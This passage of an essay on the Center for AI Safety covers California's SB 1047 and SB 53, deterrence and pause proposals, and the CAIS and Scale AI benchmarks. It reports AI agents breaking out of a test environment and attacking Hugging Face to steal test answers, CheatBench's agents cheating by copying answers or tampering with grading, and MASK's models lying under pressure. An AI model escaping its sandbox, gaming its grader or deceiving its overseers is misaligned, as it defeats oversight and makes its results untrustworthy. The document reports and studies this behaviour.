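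The Chamber also argued that developers would be liable for uses they could not control, which would discourage them from publishing their models for anyone to download and modify. The campaign answered on its site, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that developers could still publish any model once they had tested it and made a reasonable judgement about its safety. The narrower shutdown rule dealt with part of the complaint, but did not resolve the difficulty over fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model. The original developer stayed responsible for versions that other people made below the fine-tuning threshold, and these could involve nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a model's behaviour can start to change after 50 to 100 training examples. On whether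 a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range, it wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." In 2024 CAIS's own researchers published a method meant to keep a model's safeguards in place through later fine-tuning. Until such methods work reliably, a duty of care over modified copies is a serious burden on anyone who publishes a model's weights.

Investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, said the bill would hurt young companies. Wiener replied that it applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one, as West Hawaii Today reported in *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). This answers the objection well for nearly all startups, but less well for those that build on openly published models, because those startups would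 be worse off if the largest developers stopped publishing their models.

OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI and said SB 1047 would create legal uncertainty, according to ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged a veto in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047*, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to the governor about the bill in August. Wiener said he would support a federal law but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology. He also pointed out that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). Wiener was right to expect delay, as Congress had still passed no comparable law more than two years later.

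AI companies were divided on the bill. Google and Meta sent Wiener their concerns, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. In its letter, Anthropic judged the August text to be about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. It also blamed the bill's supporters for much of the opposition, saying they had underrated the danger of burdensome rules until very late. Elon Musk wrote on X that California should "probably" pass the bill. Hendrycks was advising Musk's company xAI at the time, but Musk had called for AI regulation long before.

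### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version by 49 to 15, and the Senate approved it by 29 to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Opposition in the Senate grew even as the bill became milder. The bill would have set a de facto national standard, according to Brice (2024) in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, and the industry lobbied intensely to stop it.

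Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and said that California might well have to act alone. But he objected to using a model's size as the test for regulation. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large system would face strict standards even for basic tasks.

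Newsom was right that size is a rough measure. The Assembly committee had also warned that smaller models might one day be dangerous and that models at the threshold might turn out to be harmless, so it let a regulator adjust the threshold. But a law that misses some dangerous models can still be worth having for those it covers, and including smaller models would have burdened the startups that the bill's opponents wanted to protect. Mowshowitz, writing on his blog as thezvi, disputed the complaint about use, arguing that rules on what people may do with a finished model are very hard to enforce on users and even harder to enforce on the model itself.

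### The 77% figure

CAIS lists "77% of California voters" in the coalition behind SB 1047. The number comes from a poll that David Binder Research conducted for CAIS. The poll measured support for requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The bill did require testing, but the two sides were fighting over its provisions on liability, audits and computing clusters.

Support in other polls varied with the wording. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, asked about the bill by name and found that support rose from 59% in early July to 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce found only 28% in favour after warning respondents about heavy fines for small startups and about companies leaving the state. The Chamber's question was the more slanted, and a majority of Californians probably liked the idea of the bill. The 77% is evidence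 of support for safety testing, and CAIS should have presented it that way.

### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In the summer of 2024, opponents accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest because he had co-founded and held a stake in Gray Swan AI, a company that tests and secures AI models. Once the June amendments made outside audits compulsory, critics could argue that he was campaigning for a law that would bring his company customers.

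Hendrycks responded that he would give up his equity and continue to advise Gray Swan without pay. He challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to show that their motives were equally pure. He had a real conflict of interest and should have dealt with it before the campaign began. Giving up the shares was still an effective remedy, and it cost him something. His challenge also had some merit, since investors in AI companies had far more money at stake in the bill's defeat than Gray Swan could have made from its passage.

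### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, to study the risks of leading models. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. The law also kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster.

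SB 53 dropped most of SB 1047's contentious provisions. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, or forbid them to release one that carries an unreasonable risk. An Assembly version would have required audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas under SB 1047 the developer in the example above could have been fined up to $13.2 million for a first violation.

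The new law still defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 largely because it relied on size, but a year later he accepted the same threshold with light duties attached. This suggests that how heavy the duties were had mattered more to him than his veto message implied.

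The Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had also sponsored SB 1047, sponsored it with the Secure AI Project. Calvin worked on the bill for Encode, which he had joined after leaving the Fund. CAIS therefore influenced the law mostly indirectly, through SB 1047 and the people who had worked on it.

### From state law to deterrence

By 2025 CAIS was putting more of its effort into national security. In March Hendrycks published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that every country would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A state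 that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project, and could escalate from spying to covert cyberattacks on the training run and, in the extreme case, to bombing the data centres. If every government expects this, none gains by racing ahead. The paper calls this outcome Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and uses it to argue against a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence first.

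The best-known objection is that governments cannot monitor rivals' AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Progress toward superintelligence is harder to recognise than a missile launch because it is gradual and happens mostly in software. A state might strike too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war. Hendrycks and his supporters reply that AI companies are easy to spy on, that huge data centres are hard to hide, and that a threat can deter even when neither side is certain when the other would act. This reply is convincing for data centre construction but much less so for algorithms, because a better training method needs no new building and a rival might not learn of it until the finished system was running.

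CAIS returned to the subject in 2026 with "AI Deterrence by Betrayal", which its newsletter covered under the headline "AI Betrayal Could Deter Reckless AI Use". The deterrent is the risk that an AI will betray its owner, so it would weaken as developers learned to make their systems reliable.

The Action Fund changed its language in the same direction. In its first year, it said it aimed to promote policies that reduce "societal-scale risks", CAIS's own phrase. It now says it wants to maintain American leadership in AI and protect against national security threats, and it lists chip manufacturing and the security of computing hardware first among its priorities. Its executive director, Varun Krovi, is a former congressional chief of staff who worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, the law that subsidises American chip factories. At the end of 2024, CAIS had said it looked forward to working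 with the incoming Trump administration, and the Fund's new language suited a Republican government better than talk of extinction. The Fund has no achievement from 2025 or 2026 as visible as SB 1047.

A security incident did more than lobbying to revive one of that bill's ideas, a shutdown requirement. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran then introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to throttle or fully shut down their systems. The Center for AI Safety reported on the bill in its newsletter without claiming any part in it.

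### The call for a pause

On 18 November 2026, the day he stopped advising AI companies, Hendrycks spoke at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. He said he had once favoured narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years and "we're going to need a more blunt intervention" now. Constantin (2026) reported in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks proposed an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Hendrycks thought the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI and had given politicians room to discuss a pause openly.

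He would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could also keep selling access to their existing models. In the meantime, they could make those models more reliable and secure, and help fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

SB 1047 supports much of his complaint. It was a narrow technical rule, and OpenAI, Google and Meta still did not support it after Wiener softened it to meet industry's objections. But the companies were only partly responsible for its defeat, because Newsom made the decision and gave his own reasons. Those reasons would also apply to a pause. Like SB 1047, a ban on the largest training runs would use size as a measure of danger, and it would miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

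Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, sat on the same panel and objected that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". That is an exaggeration for today's largest training runs, which need enormous data centres that few companies own. SB 1047 would already have required the operators of those centres to know which customers could train a covered model. Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja argued in AI Frontiers, CAIS's magazine, that governments could slow AI development with existing technology if they had the political will. Hodak's objection grows stronger the longer a pause lasts. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, smaller clusters will be able to produce the models that Hendrycks wants to prevent, and a government would have to monitor more and more of the world's computers to maintain its pause.

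## Measuring what AI systems can do, with Scale AI

Any rule against dangerous AI models needs a way to tell which models are dangerous. SB 1047 relied on computing power, but Newsom objected that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. The alternative is to test what a model can do. In its review of 2024, the Center for AI Safety noted that AI systems were surpassing undergraduate level on existing tests, and argued that effective oversight would depend on tracking them beyond that point.

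The older tests were no help because they had saturated, meaning that the best models all scored near the maximum. Models had passed 90% on MMLU, a broad academic exam that Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, has since saturated too. On the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* leaderboard kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% at one setting and 96.1% at another, a difference of less than half a question.

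CAIS built its best-known replacements with Scale AI, the data company that Hendrycks began advising in November 2024.

### Hazardous knowledge

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI were already collaborating in March 2024, when they released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. An earlier version had 4,157. The questions test a proxy for dangerous knowledge because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would spread it. Scale AI's Alexandr Wang and Summer Yue were co-authors, and Wang is listed beside Hendrycks at the end, where senior authors usually appear.

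WMDP is also used to test "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, so a low score is the goal. WMDP's makers developed an unlearning method of their own. According to the summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research*, it lowered scores on WMDP while preserving the model's general abilities. But a lower score is only indirect evidence of safety. Choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, and a model that fails the questions may still contain knowledge that someone could recover with more training.

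CAIS says the American and British AI safety institutes used HarmBench, its standard test of whether attackers can get harmful output from a model, when they examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

### When a safety test measures something else

In July 2024 Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues at CAIS published "Safetywashing", which examined whether safety benchmarks measure safety. They took many models' scores on a range of capability benchmarks, put the benchmarks on a common scale, and found the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models (the first principal component). Each model's value on that sum is its general-capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' results on each safety benchmark correlated with this score.

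The following table uses invented numbers to show the two extremes.

| Invented model | General capability | Safety test A | Safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| X | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Y | 60 | 65 | 80 |
| Z | 80 | 85 | 60 |
| Rank correlation with capability | | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Test A ranks the models in the same order as general capability does. A developer could raise its score simply by training a bigger model, then present the gain as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. Scores on test B are unrelated to capability, so raising them requires some other kind of work.

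The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported that most of the benchmarks, even those meant to measure safety, were highly correlated with general capability and with the computing power used in training. It concluded that much existing "safety" work was not measuring anything separate from capability. The finding gave quantitative support to CAIS's rule against research that makes systems safer only by making them more capable.

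The method has limits for deciding which tests to keep. A benchmark that scored models at random would also have a correlation of zero, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a test measures safety. A property that improves with capability can also matter a great deal. For example, a medical model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for patients, even if the improvement comes from greater general capability.

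CAIS and researchers at Scale AI applied the lesson in MASK, an honesty benchmark from March 2025. Many earlier honesty tests measured accuracy instead, meaning whether a model's beliefs are correct. MASK separates the two by testing whether a model will lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so MASK is much more like test B.

### Humanity's Last Exam

CAIS and Scale AI wanted their next test, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), to measure only capability and to be hard enough to stay useful as models improved. It consists of expert-written questions in mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other fields. According to Scale AI, the two organisations crowdsourced the questions from experts throughout the autumn of 2024. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors of accepted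 questions could also become co-authors of the paper.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how its questions were chosen. Contributors had to supply a question with one clear answer and a written solution. Leading models of the time then tried to answer it. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, while the rule for multiple-choice questions allowed for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored these questions and suggested improvements, and in a second round the organisers and expert reviewers picked the final set.

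The first release had 3,000 questions, but Phan and colleagues later reduced the set to 2,500. A model with web search could look up the answers to some of the discarded questions. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, the makers replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool.

Another language model marks the answers by comparing them with the key. HLE also measures calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on half of the questions and 50% on the rest, but gets only 10% right in each half. The gaps are 80 and 40 percentage points. HLE uses a root-mean-square error, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so this model's error would be about 63 points. The models in the 2025 paper had errors above 70, because they usually answered incorrectly and seldom stated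 low confidence when they did.

OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set in that paper, at 8%. The score was low partly because the makers had kept only questions that models such as o1 had failed. The later rise is better evidence of progress. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2". Fable's access to tools, which o1 lacked, accounts for some of the difference, but hardly for most of it.

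### Wrong answers in the key

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI for scientific research, estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of HLE's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. It partly blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

Filtering questions against models increases the share with wrong answers in the key. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong answer in the key. Good models will "fail" nearly all of those 50 by answering correctly. If they also fail 150 of the 950 sound questions, about 200 questions survive the filter, and the share that are faulty rises from 5% to about 25%. Careful review after the filter is therefore essential, and five minutes is very little time to review a question meant to be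 at the limit of human knowledge.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own estimates. Experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of questions overall, and on about 18% in a separate review of biology, chemistry and health. These rates are well below FutureHouse's, and a disagreement doesn't always mean the official answer is wrong. But 15.4% of 2,500 questions is 385. If the experts were right every time they disagreed, a perfect model would score only about 85%, and Fable's 74.2% would be close to the maximum.

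The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as half reasoning and half knowledge, with images in 272 questions, and now lists the original exam as a legacy test. The firm gives HLE-Diamond a tenth of the weight in its overall model index and runs it once per model without tools, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to the firm's "Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5". A cleaner answer key makes high scores more meaningful, but it won't delay saturation by much.

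### Paid work instead of exam questions

A model can pass an exam and still be unable to do a job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on whole projects that people had been paid to do. Scale AI and CAIS recruited 358 freelancers with verified accounts on Upwork, a marketplace for remote work, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of cleaning, and including some projects from other sources, they had 240 projects. These cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and include architecture, video production, game development and data analysis.

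Each project has a written brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost more than $10,000. An AI agent receives the brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers had first tried detailed scoring checklists, but an agent could satisfy every item with a design that no client would pay for.

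Each evaluator scores the agent's work 1 if it is worse than the professional's, 2 if it is as good and 3 if it is better. The majority decides, so scores of 1, 2 and 2 count as a success. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds. The researchers also compared agents with one another and converted the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. These ratings can show partial progress on projects that every agent fails.

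| Agent, October 2025 | Automation rate | Value of completed projects | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 | 411 |

A rate of 2.5% is about six projects, so the order of the top agents depends on one or two projects. Manus earned only 1.2% of the projects' total value of $143,991, so the ones it completed successfully were mostly cheaper than average. The agents did best on audio editing, logos, report writing and simple data visualisations. Evaluators marked 45.6% of deliverables as poor in quality, 35.7% as incomplete and 17.6% as having corrupted files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes.

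Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost everything fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' audit of every deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success supports the result better than the agreement rate does.

The 2.5% result comes from agents that are now more than a year old, and agents have since become much better at long tasks. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to a client or working in a team, so an agent that scored 100% could still be a poor substitute for many freelancers. The result was still a useful correction in late 2025, when high exam scores could easily make AI seem ready to take over most office work.

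### General intelligence and conduct

HLE measures expert knowledge and the Remote Labor Index measures paid work. In October 2025, Hendrycks and a large group of co-authors published "A Definition of AGI", an attempt to measure general ability. Companies and critics often invoke artificial general intelligence (AGI) but seldom define it. The paper defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results, and scores models on each ability. GPT-4 reached 27% of the human standard and GPT-5 just under 60%.

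With the definition, researchers can identify what a model still lacks, such as long-term memory. But psychologists derived the theory from people, and a person who is strong in one ability tends to be strong in the others. A model can far exceed any adult in one ability and be very poor at another, so two models with the same total score may be very different. The total is also a poor measure of danger, since a system could be superhuman at computer hacking and still fall well short of the definition.

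In 2026 CAIS gave more attention to how models behave. "AI Wellbeing", published in April, measures what the authors call functional wellbeing, or whether a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. They used several independent measures, which agreed more closely in larger models. This agreement suggests a stable pattern in behaviour, but the authors do not conclude that the models are conscious. A model could produce the same pattern without feeling anything if it had learned a consistent human-like character from its training text.

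CheatBench followed in September. It gives agents difficult assignments in ten categories, with opportunities to cheat, and researchers examine the agents' actions to identify attempts. Developers often train agents by rewarding high scores, which an agent can earn by finding hidden answers, copying another agent's submission or tampering with the grading. Cheating is also a problem for CAIS's capability tests, because a score doesn't measure ability if the agent found the answers instead of solving the problems.

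### Giving developers a target

CAIS warns that developers are racing toward dangerous systems, and hard capability tests give them a target to compete over. CAIS lists both HLE and the Remote Labor Index under "Capability Benchmark". Neither project breaks the letter of CAIS's rule on capability research, because a test does not improve a model. But a famous test can encourage other people to do the kind of work that the rule is meant to avoid.

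CAIS justifies these projects with the argument it made in 2024, that people cannot oversee abilities they do not track. The argument is strongest for results that could change a decision. The Remote Labor Index can help a legislator judge whether AI will soon replace office workers, while a gain of a few points on an academic exam is much harder to turn into policy.

HLE could also help developers train models more than the Remote Labor Index could. Most of HLE's questions are public and have short answers that a machine can mark, and developers can easily write similar ones for training. In the Remote Labor Index, 230 of the 240 projects are private. Marking one agent takes about 137 hours of human work, with three evaluators per project and 11.4 minutes per evaluation, so the index would be a slow and expensive source of training rewards.

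HLE probably did little to speed up AI overall, because developers already had many other targets and the same models improved on tests of every kind. But CAIS cannot easily defend HLE by saying that others would have done the same anyway, because in its 2026 campaign it rejected a similar argument from Anthropic for staying at the frontier.

### A partner with customers to please

Scale AI sells training data and evaluation to companies whose models it helps to test. An exam showing that models lack expert knowledge is good advertising for a company that can supply expert-written data, but Scale AI also has a reason not to embarrass its customers. Hendrycks also had a conflict of interest, because he was advising both Scale AI and xAI when the Remote Labor Index ranked xAI's Grok 4 joint second.

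None of the published results appears biased towards a Scale AI customer. Every model did badly on both tests at first, and Grok 4 led GPT-5 in the index by only one project. The conflict of interest would matter more if Scale AI could give some developers early access to private questions, or if its software for running the agents suited some models better than others. The second is a real possibility, since Mazeika and colleagues used Scale AI's software to run models that could operate a computer, but GPT-5 did twice as well with a different, text-based setup, and they reported that result instead.

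The conflict grew in June 2025, when Meta, a developer of AI models, bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion. Wang left to lead AI work at Meta, but the partnership with CAIS continued. When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, many of its authors still worked at Scale AI. According to a note beside their names, Wang and Yue had done their part before leaving. None of the six agents in the first results came from Meta. In January 2026, Nature published HLE as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), with CAIS and Scale AI as lead authors.

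Outside testing is the best protection against a conflict like this, and HLE allows it. Artificial Analysis can run the questions itself and publish scores independently of Scale AI. Outsiders cannot test systems on the Remote Labor Index's private projects. They have the evaluation software and ten sample projects, but they have to trust CAIS and Scale AI for the headline results.
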